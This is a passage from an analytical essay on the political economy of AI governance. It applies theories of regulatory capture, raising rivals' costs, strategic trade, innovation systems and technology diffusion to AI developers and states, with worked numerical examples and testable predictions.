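Stigler listed four things that industries want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitutes (or for complementary products), and price-fixing. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Airlines also supported federal subsidies for airports because airports complement air travel. An AI developer's complements include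 chips and electricity, and its substitutes include models that anyone can download for free.

Some industries can't get these favours. Stigler thought that entry controls would be nearly impossible to enforce in domestic service, and that price-fixing would fail for used cars because no two are alike. Organised customers are another obstacle. In his comparison of professions, businesses, which have a reason to fight licensing, less often employed members of the licensed ones. His evidence was thin, and in a related comparison of American states more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant. Still, entry to the AI industry should be harder to restrict than entry to the airline industry, because AI developers sell to businesses and software crosses borders easily.

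Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, softened Stigler's theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator wants political support, and gains some when industry profits rise but loses some when voters pay higher prices. If an industry sells 10 − p units at price p and each unit costs 2 to make, a monopolist would charge 6 and earn 16. Lowering the price to 5 would cost the industry only 1, while its customers would gain 4.5. Even a regulator that valued a dollar of profit as much as four dollars of benefit to customers would prefer a price of 5 to 6, though its ideal price would be about 5.4. A small cut from the monopoly price costs the industry almost nothing and helps customers, so only a regulator that gave customers no weight would leave the price there.

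Peltzman later added that rules with real benefits can still favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his examples: established drug companies can afford safety trials more easily than small innovators, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market.

### When a costly rule is good for business

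A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors leave the market. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it is profitable even if the rivals survive, because rivals with higher costs produce less. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

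In their model, one dominant firm faces many small competitors. The strategy is profitable if, at the dominant firm's old level of output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. The rise in price is

ΔMC / (1 + ε/((1 − σ)η))

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the small firms to make one more unit, σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, and η measures how strongly the small firms' output does. If σ is one half, ε is 1 and η is 2, the price rises by half of the small firms' extra cost. A standard that costs them $2 per unit then benefits the dominant firm as long as it adds less than $1 to the dominant firm's own average cost. If customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the strategy gains nothing.

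Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the classic models of raising rivals' costs deal with variable costs. Many safety duties, however, have largely fixed costs. A company has to write a safety plan and hire compliance staff whether it has ten thousand customers or ten million. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it helps a large firm mainly by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from entering.

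Suppose a market for AI subscriptions has one large firm with 10 million customers and ten small firms with 500,000 each. Each customer brings in $20 a year after the cost of serving them, so the large firm earns $200 million a year and each small firm earns $10 million. A new rule costs every firm the same amount each year, and the small firms close if that amount exceeds their earnings. If they close, half their customers move to the large firm and the rest give up the product. Prices stay the same.

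| Yearly cost of the rule per firm | Cost per existing customer, large firm | Cost per existing customer, small firm | What small firms do | Change in the large firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.50 | $10 | stay | −$5 million |
| $15 million | $1.50 | $30 | close | +$35 million |
| $45 million | $4.50 | $90 | close | +$5 million |
| $60 million | $6.00 | $120 | close | −$10 million |

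The large firm gains only if the rule costs between $10 million and $50 million. A cheaper rule leaves its competitors in business, and a more expensive one costs the firm more than it would gain from their customers. The firm therefore supports only rules within this range, whereas in the race model with no information, a firm's support keeps growing as the rule gets stricter.

The rule's design matters as much as its cost. If the law exempts small firms, the large firm pays $15 million and gains nothing. It also gains nothing if the cost grows with the number of customers, because the small firms can then afford to stay. A large firm has less reason to want the rule if it must share the displaced customers with other large firms. Two firms of equal size would each gain $25 million before paying for the rule. Five would each gain $10 million, which is no more than the cost of a rule just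 strict enough to close the small firms.

Real AI start-ups complicate the example because investors may fund a company for years before it earns anything. A rule may therefore have to cost a start-up far more than its current earnings to put it out of business. A large firm that supports a moderately expensive rule to eliminate such rivals could spend the money and still face them.

### Moral campaigners and quiet issues

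In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He hoped to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew plenty. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would get rid of those rules.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) argues that interest groups do best when there is a broad public concern whose "solution" happens to move money in their direction. Its example is the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe could be the Baptists, and established developers the bootleggers.

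Regulators have their own reasons to prefer a clumsy rule that treats everyone the same, since it is easier to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong. Yandle described petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for less money. An AI regulator might choose a single test for all models for the same reasons, without any company asking for it.

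Yandle's theory is about which rules pass and what form they take, so it can't show whether those rules are needed. Advanced AI could be as dangerous as the moral campaigners say even if established developers profit from the resulting law.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how voters' attention affects business influence by comparing political fights over corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan. When few voters followed the subject, politicians and journalists deferred to managers' expertise, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise and access count for less.

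Culpepper and Yandle can both be right if public concern gets a law passed and companies then shape the technical details after most people have stopped paying attention. They seem to disagree because Yandle argues that commercial interests need a public concern to justify the rules they want.

### Money, expertise and shared assumptions

The oldest explanation of capture is money. In Stigler's account, an industry that wants regulation offers a political party votes and resources in return, such as campaign contributions or a businessman's help with fundraising. He suspected that so many politicians were lawyers because everyone needs a lawyer, which makes a congressman's law firm a convenient place to send payment. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry, or fear that a company will retaliate in court or in the next election.

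Even an honest official with nothing personal to gain or fear can be captured through information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in technology policy, lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people with expertise, and that dominant technology companies supply it while having a stake in the outcome. AI developers are unusually well placed to do this because they may be the only ones who know how they trained a model or what it did in their tests.

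Cultural capture is harder to detect. An official who regularly meets with the same industry may start to think like its managers and struggle to imagine any other approach. Carpenter and Moss adopt the term from the legal scholar James Kwak in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They expect firms to use this kind of influence mostly to weaken rules, because lower costs benefit every firm, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

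A remedy for one of these channels may do little about the others. Limits on donations, for example, don't give a ministry staff who can check a developer's test results. A government laboratory can provide them, but if they come from the leading AI companies and expect to return, they may bring the companies' assumptions with them.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They count an industry's influence as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and results from the industry's own intent and action. To show that capture has happened, an investigator should

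1. say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could prove wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry meant to cause this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to have the new railway commission abolished. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while gradually adopting the railways' view. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what Olney expected the commission to do.

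Carpenter and Moss also discuss limits on cotton dust in American factories. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied with them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that laws also last because of inertia, public support or the many obstacles to changing them in American politics. Similarly, an AI company that stops complaining about a safety law does not necessarily value it as a barrier to newcomers.

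The test is so strict that it may exclude genuine cases. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that perhaps no case satisfies it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss found the proof of the airlines' intent and action incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the example that comes closest. They accept that their standard will miss some capture, because they consider false accusations the more common error.

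They also separate the question of whether an industry influenced a rule from the question of whether the public would be better off without it, which Stigler had treated as one. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the rule still does more good than harm. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or completely replaced. In a third form, corrosive capture, industry gets rules weakened or dismantled, for example by having a lenient national rule override stricter state laws. Stigler described industries that obtained regulation, but the cases that have caused the most alarm in recent decades are mostly corrosive.

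### Can safety rules protect AI incumbents?

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) applies some of this reasoning to large models that companies can adapt to many uses. Such models are very expensive to train and cheap to run, so the market for the best ones tends towards monopoly even without help from the state. Vipra and Korinek warn that limits on computing power could strengthen existing barriers to entry and that safety standards could create new ones. Compliance costs are largely fixed, which puts established companies in the position of the large firm in the subscription example. They add that this effect doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A company that sincerely fears its own technology may propose the same rule as one that wants to get rid of competitors.

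They want governments to keep the market open to challengers and hold the leading developers to high standards, somewhat like public utilities. Fierce competition could tempt developers to skimp on safety, as in the race models. A monopolist would have less reason to hurry, but it could use its profits to build more dangerous systems faster, and it would have more influence over its regulator. One of their suggestions is a licence for running a foundation model business. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of entry control, so a government that adopted the idea would have to write the licence's conditions carefully.

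Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. These outcomes are closer to corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, than to the capture Stigler described, in which industry uses regulation to protect itself from competition.

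Agenda-setting was the most common channel of influence, mentioned in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in 9. Cultural capture through the companies' high status came up in 7, as did influence over the media. Most of these channels work through ideas and expertise, which fits a technical field where governments know less than companies. But the study recorded what a small group of experts believed about industry influence. It did not trace a particular rule from a company's proposal to its adoption, so it does not meet the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, nor was it designed to.

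Fear of capture can also benefit the people it is meant to restrain. Carpenter and Moss describe how easily writers since Stigler have moved from finding capture to recommending deregulation. Their example is *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), in which Simeon Djankov and colleagues found no visible social benefit from strict rules on starting a business. Djankov and others at the World Bank then set up a programme that urged governments around the world to relax such rules.

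*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this argument to AI, citing capture as a reason not to create a central government regulator. It adds that AI developers would try to influence such a body, and so would teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who also have livelihoods to protect. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture instead.

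These warnings are reasonable, but an AI company that wants no regulation could repeat them word for word. If the company used them to defeat a rule that would have served the public, that would be corrosive capture. Capture theory therefore gives no general reason to prefer fewer rules, and Vipra and Korinek list capture among the reasons to regulate early. A useful accusation of capture has to identify the harmful part of a rule and who put it there.

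### What to expect of AI firms

The predictions below use only premises available before 2021. A firm can support one rule and oppose another without contradicting any of these predictions, so a fair test must identify who gains from a rule before checking who lobbied for it.

1. AI developers will organise earlier than the people their products affect and will spend more on lobbying, with the richest firms paying most of the bill. This follows from Olson. A lasting consumer movement that matched the developers' spending without offering its members private benefits would count against it.

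2. The leading developers will seek the favours on Stigler's list: public money, control of entry, and help with complements such as chips and electricity or against substitutes such as free models. Price-fixing is unlikely because AI products differ so much in quality. Each of the others counts separately, so if developers obtain subsidies but never try to restrict entry, Stigler's central hypothesis has failed.

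3. Large developers will support safety rules with mostly fixed costs if those costs fall harder on their rivals, and will oppose rules that exempt small firms or whose costs grow with size. Small developers will take the opposite side. This is the sharpest difference from the race model, in which firms that fear a disaster support a strict rule for everyone even if it gives them no advantage over their competitors. If large developers steadily support expensive rules that apply only to them, Salop and Scheffman's account does not explain their behaviour.

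4. When a rule offers no competitive advantage, firms will try to weaken it, delay it or replace it with a more lenient national law. They will be more united in these efforts than in seeking barriers to entry, as Carpenter and Moss's argument implies. The prediction fails if firms accept such rules without resistance, or if they agree on entry barriers more readily than on deregulation.

5. AI safety laws will pass more easily when both moral campaigners and a group with a commercial interest support them, and the final text will be closer to what the commercial group wanted. Yandle's theory would be in trouble if major laws repeatedly passed against the united opposition of industry, with no business standing to gain.

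6. Companies will get their way more often in technical standards, guidance and enforcement than in widely reported votes, and will lose ground as public attention to AI grows. This is Culpepper's argument applied to a new industry. An equal or better success rate in the most public disputes would contradict it.

7. Governments without experts of their own will write rules that rely on the developers' definitions, tests and reports, and governments with independent experts will do so less. If the two groups of governments end up with equally dependent rules, information is probably not the main channel of influence.

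8. Developers will get less than they ask for when other organised groups, such as business customers, unions or media companies, have something to lose. Stigler and Peltzman both expect politicians to balance competing demands. A pattern in which developers win all of their main demands against such opponents would suggest that their power exceeds what either theory allows.

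## What do theories of industrial policy and innovation systems predict about states?

Olson and Stigler explained what industries get from governments. Other scholars have studied why governments try to create industries, and why some succeed while others waste their money. In their accounts, a state can be an investor, a customer or a trainer of engineers, and it can have a reason to compete even without an enemy.

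### Why the same technology develops differently

The British economist Christopher Freeman was probably the first to write about a "national system of innovation", in a 1987 book on Japan. The OECD's *National Innovation Systems* (1997) reprints his definition, which covers the public and private institutions whose interactions "initiate, import, modify and diffuse new technologies". Because this definition includes importing technologies, a country can have a good innovation system without inventing much itself.

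Bengt-Åke Lundvall, an economist at Aalborg University, described the parts of a national innovation system in a 1992 introduction that is reprinted in *The Learning Economy and the Economics of Hope*. Countries differ in how firms organise themselves and deal with each other, what the public sector does, how the financial sector works, and how much research is done and by whom. Lundvall admitted that the 1992 book neglected education and training, which are also very important. Richard Nelson, an American economist, defined the system more narrowly, concentrating on the universities, companies and government bodies that produce new knowledge. His essay *National Innovation Systems* describes the study behind the 1993 book of the same name, which compared 15 countries, including the United States, Japan, Korea and Argentina.

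The parts of an innovation system pass knowledge to each other. The OECD tracks four flows: between firms, between firms and public research, from the makers of a technology to the firms that adopt it, and through people changing jobs. Knowledge also flows back from users to developers and researchers. If a hospital tries out a program that reads X-rays, the developer learns from the doctors' complaints what to fix, and may then need new research. An older "linear" model left out this feedback and treated more science as leading directly to more products.

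In Lundvall's theory, people learn much from routine work, so new technology tends to emerge in areas close to what a country already does. Countries that export a lot of food, for example, also tend to export farm machinery, because their farmers are knowledgeable and demanding customers. Much of this learning depends on unwritten know-how, which people share more easily if they have a language and habits in common. Written scientific knowledge crosses borders more easily. AI involves both kinds of knowledge, since anyone can read a published paper, but experience in running a very large training project spreads mostly when the people who have it move.

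National rules can also change how firms use the same invention. German dye companies pioneered the in-house research laboratory in the late nineteenth century, and large American firms soon copied it. Unlike Germany, the United States had an antitrust law. Courts used it against price-fixing, and after a 1904 Supreme Court decision it also discouraged mergers between competitors. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Change and the Evolution of the U.S. National Innovation System 1880-1990*, many large American firms responded by using their laboratories to move into new lines of business. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, used research to expand beyond explosives.

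The evidence that links between institutions improve innovation is weaker than the case histories suggest. Norwegian and Finnish studies found that new products made up a larger share of sales at firms in cooperative ventures, but the OECD conceded that other factors may have contributed. Innovative firms may attract more partners. A useful prediction also has to name the institution in advance, because almost any difference between two countries' AI industries could have an institutional explanation.

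### Ministries that build industries

In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson argued that Japan had a developmental state, which puts economic growth first and chooses industries to promote. The American government, by contrast, mainly set rules for competition and left the results to the market. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had a small staff of elite officials whom politicians largely protected from interest groups. It worked through private firms, using cheap loans, import controls and informal pressure that it could back with its control over permits. Around 1960 it let IBM manufacture computers in Japan only after the company agreed to license its patents to Japanese competitors.

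MITI's officials had to know an industry well without serving its interests. The sociologist Peter Evans made this combination central to *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compares the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India. An agency is autonomous if it hires on merit and offers long careers, so that its staff have goals of their own. It is embedded if they are in constant contact with companies. It needs the contacts to learn what firms can do, and the autonomy to avoid handing out favours. Evans thought Korea came closest to having both.

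The same close contact worries theorists of capture, and from the outside it can be hard to tell an embedded agency from a captured one. The best sign is probably whether the agency ever withdraws support from a firm that fails to deliver. Evans also saw that success weakens the agency, because the firms it helped create eventually need it less. The leading AI developers already had rich backers by 2020, so a ministry that wanted to guide them would have started with far less leverage than MITI had over Japanese computer makers.

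### The security state and the uses of a threat

Linda Weiss, an Australian political scientist, argued in *America Inc.?* (2014) that since the Second World War a group of American agencies concerned with national security has invested heavily in new technology to stay ahead of military rivals. Commercial industries grew out of this effort, although creating them was not its main aim. Weiss therefore disputed the country's frequent claim that it has no industrial policy.

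The spending figures fit this argument. In the 1930s the federal government paid for between 12 and 20 percent of American research and development. From 1953 to 1978 it paid for more than half. In some years around 1960, defence research alone made up nearly half of the national total. The armed forces also bought early transistors and integrated circuits in large quantities. They cared more about performance than price, and their orders gave manufacturers the experience to make later versions cheaply enough for civilians. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Pathways of Technological Diffusion in Japan* contrasts this with Japan, which never subordinated its economic interests to defence and where companies put transistors into pocket radios.

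Military money did not always help civilian industry. BBVA OpenMind reports that military demand harmed American makers of computer-controlled machine tools, and that reactors first designed for military use adapted poorly to civilian power. By the 1990s, military information technology lagged behind civilian technology in some areas. Weiss argued that the agencies therefore had to make their projects commercially attractive to firms that no longer needed them. In 1999, for instance, the CIA set up a venture capital fund, In-Q-Tel. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, quotes Weiss's description of such arrangements as a "merging or fusion of public and private resources".

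Mark Zachary Taylor, another political scientist, tried to explain why some states make this effort and others don't. People who lose from new technology, such as workers with outdated skills and owners of old factories, resist it. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), Taylor argued that governments overcome this resistance when threats from abroad are more serious than conflicts at home. The threat can be military or economic, as when a country depends on imported fuel and can pay for it only by exporting advanced goods. Taiwan and Israel fit the theory well. A country with equally dangerous neighbours but bitter divisions at home should innovate less, because its groups fight over the money.

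A threat from a rival makes a state take less care in a race model, and spend more on research and education in Taylor's theory. Both could happen at once, so only the higher spending would be evidence for Taylor's theory. Anyone testing it also has to measure the threat before looking at the innovation.

### Two governments and one aircraft market

In the early 1980s, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a government can sometimes make its country richer by subsidising a firm that competes abroad. *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) explained their reasoning with an invented example. Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe can each choose to build a new aircraft, which they would sell only to other countries. The market has room for only one producer. The first number in each pair is Boeing's profit and the second is Airbus's.

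| | Airbus enters | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing enters** | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| **Boeing stays out** | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

If Boeing has a head start, it enters the market, Airbus stays out, and America gains 100. But if Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 before Boeing commits itself, Airbus will enter whether or not Boeing does, because it earns 5 when both firms enter and 110 when it enters alone. Boeing would then lose 5 by entering, so it stays out. European taxpayers pay 10, Airbus earns 110, and Europe gains 100 at America's expense.

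Europe's subsidy may not drive Boeing out if Boeing has already built its factory or doubts that Europe will pay. America can also respond with its own subsidy. If both governments have promised 10, both firms enter and each earns 5, including the subsidy. Each country then loses 5, because its taxpayers have paid 10.

*Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) adds an example in which both firms would make money without help. Each country earns 25 if neither government subsidises exports. If only one subsidises, it earns 35 and the other earns 5, because the subsidised firm takes sales from its rival. If both subsidise, each earns 10. Here are the gains in both examples, with America's first.

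| Which governments subsidise | Market with room for one firm | Market with room for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100, 0 | 25, 25 |
| Only America | 100, 0 | 35, 5 |
| Only Europe | 0, 100 | 5, 35 |
| Both | −5, −5 | 10, 10 |

In the market with room for both, each government does better by subsidising whether or not the other does, so this is a prisoners' dilemma like the one between Lab A and Lab B. In the market with room for one, a government that knows its rival will subsidise does better by giving up, since 0 is better than −5. This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Spencer and Brander call the outcome "indeterminate".

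### How a subsidy contest differs from an arms race

People often describe an arms race as a prisoners' dilemma too, but it differs from a subsidy contest in ways that affect what governments should do about AI.

Strategic trade theory predicts subsidy contests even between allies. In the aircraft examples, the American and European governments don't mind each other's success, but each wants the profits for its own country. Armstrong's model, which is built on enmity, doesn't predict such contests, because teams that don't care who wins choose full safety.

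The losses in a subsidy contest also differ from those in an arms race. When both governments subsidise aircraft exports, their taxpayers lose money but airlines in other countries get cheaper aircraft. Two states that build more missiles against each other give outsiders no comparable benefit, and a race that sacrifices safety can harm everyone. Subsidy contests should be easier to end, because a government that drops out of the aircraft market loses some income, while one that drops out of an arms race may fear for its survival.

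When both governments subsidise in the market with room for one company, each country loses 5 but each company makes 5. Both governments would be better off if they could agree to stop, but neither company would want its own government to do so. Krugman, like Olson, expected the few who gain from such policies to have more influence than the many who pay for them. A race model with a single payoff for each country leaves out this reason for subsidies to persist. The real aircraft industry looks like a long contest, in which Boeing stayed in the market after Airbus entered. Baldwin and Krugman report that Airbus first won a significant share in the late 1970s, after European governments had long treated aircraft as a strategic industry.

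Krugman used the example to explain the new theory, but doubted that governments should act on it. Officials rarely know the payoffs, and the best policy can change from an export subsidy to an export tax if firms compete in a different way. A subsidised industry also bids up the price of scarce resources. If a government paid AI laboratories to expand, they would hire engineers away from robotics companies and hospitals. If the market has room for four or five producers, competition between them passes the subsidy on to foreign customers as lower prices. Governments would therefore have a better chance of capturing profits in advanced chips, which few companies can make, than in applications that thousands of start-ups can write.

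Governments also support industries because useful knowledge spreads from them to other firms. This support creates conflict between countries only if the knowledge stays at home. A foreign competitor can take a product apart and learn from it, so Krugman thought national advantage was most likely to come from places like Silicon Valley, where people share knowledge in person.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

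The prize considered so far is an industry's profits. A general purpose technology such as electricity is used in most sectors and changes how they work, so most of its value lies outside the industry that makes it. If an industry that makes up 2 percent of an economy doubles its output, the economy grows by 2 percent. A technology that raises output by 5 percent in industries that make up 80 percent of the economy adds 4 percent.

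Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, builds on this difference in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general purpose technology through its economy most successfully gains the most power, even if another country invented it. The usual explanation is that a country gains power by dominating a new "leading sector" and collecting monopoly profits. In Ding's account, spreading a technology takes many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors, to adapt it to places like a mine or an insurance office. He calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers skill infrastructure.

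Ding uses Japan to test the two explanations. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total economy about 71 percent. If leading sectors were decisive, Japan should have continued to catch up, but it fell behind. Ding cites evidence that computers spread faster and more widely in the United States, including in services, and that American universities trained more people in software engineering. The productivity boom of the late 1990s followed. Ding also compared a larger group of countries to see whether those with better software training used computers more.

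In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, David Kang gives reasons other than slow computerisation for Japan's failure to overtake the United States. Japan had about half as many people, so it would have needed about twice the US income per person to have a larger economy. Its governments also failed to carry out reforms, and its economy grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger by measures that combine size and efficiency. His answer shows that there was a challenge to explain, but not that slow computerisation was the main reason it failed. The case is strong evidence against the leading-sector theory but weaker evidence for Ding's own theory.

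Daniel Drezner criticises Ding's book for leaving out politics. In reply, Ding argues that the benefits of spreading a technology go to many scattered users, while support for a leading sector goes to a small group of winners. This closely fits Olson's theory. A government may therefore know that training matters more and still give most of its money to a few famous firms.

Ding's theory of great powers is too recent for the test, but the test can use several of its premises, which are much older. Even Ding (2021), an Oxford doctoral thesis that already contains the full argument, came after the cutoff. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined general purpose technologies in 1995 by their wide use, continual improvement and ability to prompt further inventions. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories took decades to benefit from electricity, because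 owners first had to redesign buildings and workflows around electric motors. Freeman and Lundvall had both included the spread and use of technology in their definitions of an innovation system.

### Could AI restore the advantage of being first?

Unlike electric motors, AI might be able to design better versions of itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". If AI speeds up its own development in this way, a small lead could become decisive before other countries have time to adopt the technology.

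Suppose one country is always a year behind another on the same path. If capability grows by 20 percent a year, the leader is always 20 percent ahead. Suppose instead that the percentage growth rate doubles whenever capability doubles. Mathematically, the leader's capability then becomes infinite at some date T, and at an earlier time t it is (T − t + 1)/(T − t) times the follower's. Ten years before T, the leader is only 10 percent ahead. A year before, it is twice as capable, and about five weeks before, it is eleven times as capable. Shortages of chips or electricity, or slow experiments, would slow this growth at some point, but the leader could gain a great deal before then. The calculation also assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader's work.

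This objection is strongest where software alone brings power, as it might in hacking or weapons research. Elsewhere, somebody still has to connect the system to factories, power grids and hospitals, and laws and old equipment can slow that down. In their review, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a different question, whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly that its "self-replication" becomes the main force behind its spread. If AI can do the work of the engineers who would have installed it, a country needs fewer trained people, which weakens an important part of Ding's mechanism.

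An AI system that installs itself easily could help followers as much as leaders, because it will do so in other countries too unless its owner or government keeps it at home. Faster self-improvement therefore favours the inventor most if the inventor can keep the technology secret. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has a stronger reason to guard its laboratories than one that expects AI to resemble electricity, which has more reason to train people to install and use it.

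### What to expect of states

All of these predictions are derived from theory published by the end of 2020.

1. Governments will subsidise AI and soften rules for their own companies even when the main competitor belongs to an ally. This follows from Brander and Spencer and is the clearest difference from race models, in which rivalry depends on hostility. If governments support their industries only against enemies, strategic trade theory adds little.

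2. States will promote AI through the institutions they already have. The United States should rely on military research, universities and privately financed firms, and countries with strong economic ministries should rely on plans and directed credit. Lundvall and Johnson would both have difficulty explaining a rapid convergence on the same methods.

3. Subsidies in industries with few producers, such as advanced chips, will provoke subsidies elsewhere, and governments will keep paying after the likely returns have fallen. Krugman's account of interest groups implies this persistence. The prediction fails if governments usually give up once a rival has committed itself, as they should in the market with room for one firm.

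4. Governments will spend more on leading developers and chipmakers than on helping ordinary firms adopt AI, because the beneficiaries are fewer and better organised. Larger and lasting budgets for training and adoption would count against it.

5. The American security agencies will act mainly as investors and early customers of AI firms and will not try to own them. They will also offer terms that suit the firms' commercial business. This is Weiss's argument, and either nationalisation or a retreat of the security agencies from AI would contradict it.

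6. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or knowledge abroad, will be narrower than security officials want. The state depends on companies that need foreign sales to pay for research, so it will grant licences and exceptions. Strict controls that last for years against the united opposition of the leading firms would show that security outweighs this dependence.

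7. States that face serious threats abroad and mild conflicts at home will increase their spending on AI research and technical education the most. Taylor's theory fails if deeply divided countries respond to similar threats just as strongly.

8. Industrial policy will work better where agencies hire on merit, know the companies well and can cut off firms that fail. Evans would expect the same subsidy to produce mostly rents elsewhere. If the quality of the agency makes no visible difference, his explanation is wrong for AI.

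9. AI will raise national productivity only after a delay, and most in countries with many people who can adapt it to ordinary work, whether or not those countries built the best systems. Bresnahan, Trajtenberg and David supply the premises. A country that pulls far ahead economically by leading in AI development, before most of its industries have adopted the technology, would be evidence for the advantage of being first.

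## How much political economy did early AI governance contain?

Nearly all the classic work on lobbying, industrial policy and innovation systems was in print by 2018, when AI governance was becoming an organised field. The field's best-known models are about races, but its researchers' reading lists, research plans and longer studies suggest that they paid attention to some of this older work.

### A reading list about races

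*Syllabus* (Zwetsloot 2018) collects readings on AI and international security for newcomers to either subject. It grew out of a two-week research camp at Yale in May 2018, which concentrated on arms control and arms races. It contains some of the best evidence that early AI governance neglected political economy, because Zwetsloot admitted that international economic competition, domestic industrial policy and domestic politics were "somewhat absent" and hoped to fill the gaps later.

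Nearly thirty of the readings deal with races, including arms races, the spread of weapons, preventive war and competition between companies for patents. The closing section, on governments and technology, has five, including Taylor's *The Politics of Innovation*. The short section on domestic politics covers only why American politicians support or oppose arms control.

Zwetsloot also saw that theories of arms races might not fit AI very well. Most thinking about arms races starts from the fact that a government that buys missiles has less money for other things. Investments in AI can earn their money back, so a government may keep spending on AI even when it has no enemy to fear. That competition would be closer to a subsidy contest over aircraft than to a missile race. Only three of the readings were specifically about an AI race, and Zwetsloot warned that none went very deep.

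However, a syllabus on international security was likely to contain little economics. Zwetsloot told readers that a forthcoming agenda by Dafoe would discuss all the missing topics at least briefly. The syllabus is therefore better evidence of what these researchers taught newcomers first than of what they knew.

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum made a broader complaint in their 2021 review of the literature on AI and collective action. The review covered corporate, military and long-term races, and possible solutions through government regulation, private markets and self-organising communities. They found a sizeable literature but judged it poorly grounded in the wider social science of collective action. This criticism is more serious than a gap in a security syllabus, because race models are about collective action and Olson's book on the subject had been available for more than fifty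 years.

### Two pages of questions

The agenda that Dafoe published in August 2018 has a section on international political economy, the study of how politics between countries affects the production and distribution of wealth. It begins with the advantages of size. A company with good AI attracts customers, whose data help it improve its AI, and serving one more customer costs very little. Dafoe thought that a few firms might therefore capture most of the value from AI services, and asked questions about four consequences:

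- **Competition between companies.** Do AI companies patent their inventions or keep them secret?
- **Support for national industries.** Will governments back "national champions", as strategic trade theory suggests? Can a country like Canada keep the returns on its investments, or will its talent move to places like Silicon Valley?
- **Shares of the profits.** How can countries without leading companies capture some of the income? How much does China gain from its ability to direct its economy, collect data and exclude competitors, and what would the United States do to protect its lead?
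- **Taxes.** If governments make AI companies pay for retraining and redistribution, will the companies move abroad, and will countries then compete to tax them least?

An economist who had read Brander, Spencer and Krugman would have recognised most of these questions. But the questions take up only about two of the agenda's roughly fifty pages, while races and ways to avoid or end them take up more than four.

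Dafoe's reason for treating the economic questions as secondary was that they would matter most while AI had no strategic military value. Once it did, security concerns would probably override the economic ones, or at least strongly influence them. Business interests kept their influence even in the American security agencies' technology projects that Weiss studied, which gives some grounds for doubt. Dafoe did note that many insights from political economy would apply to security too.

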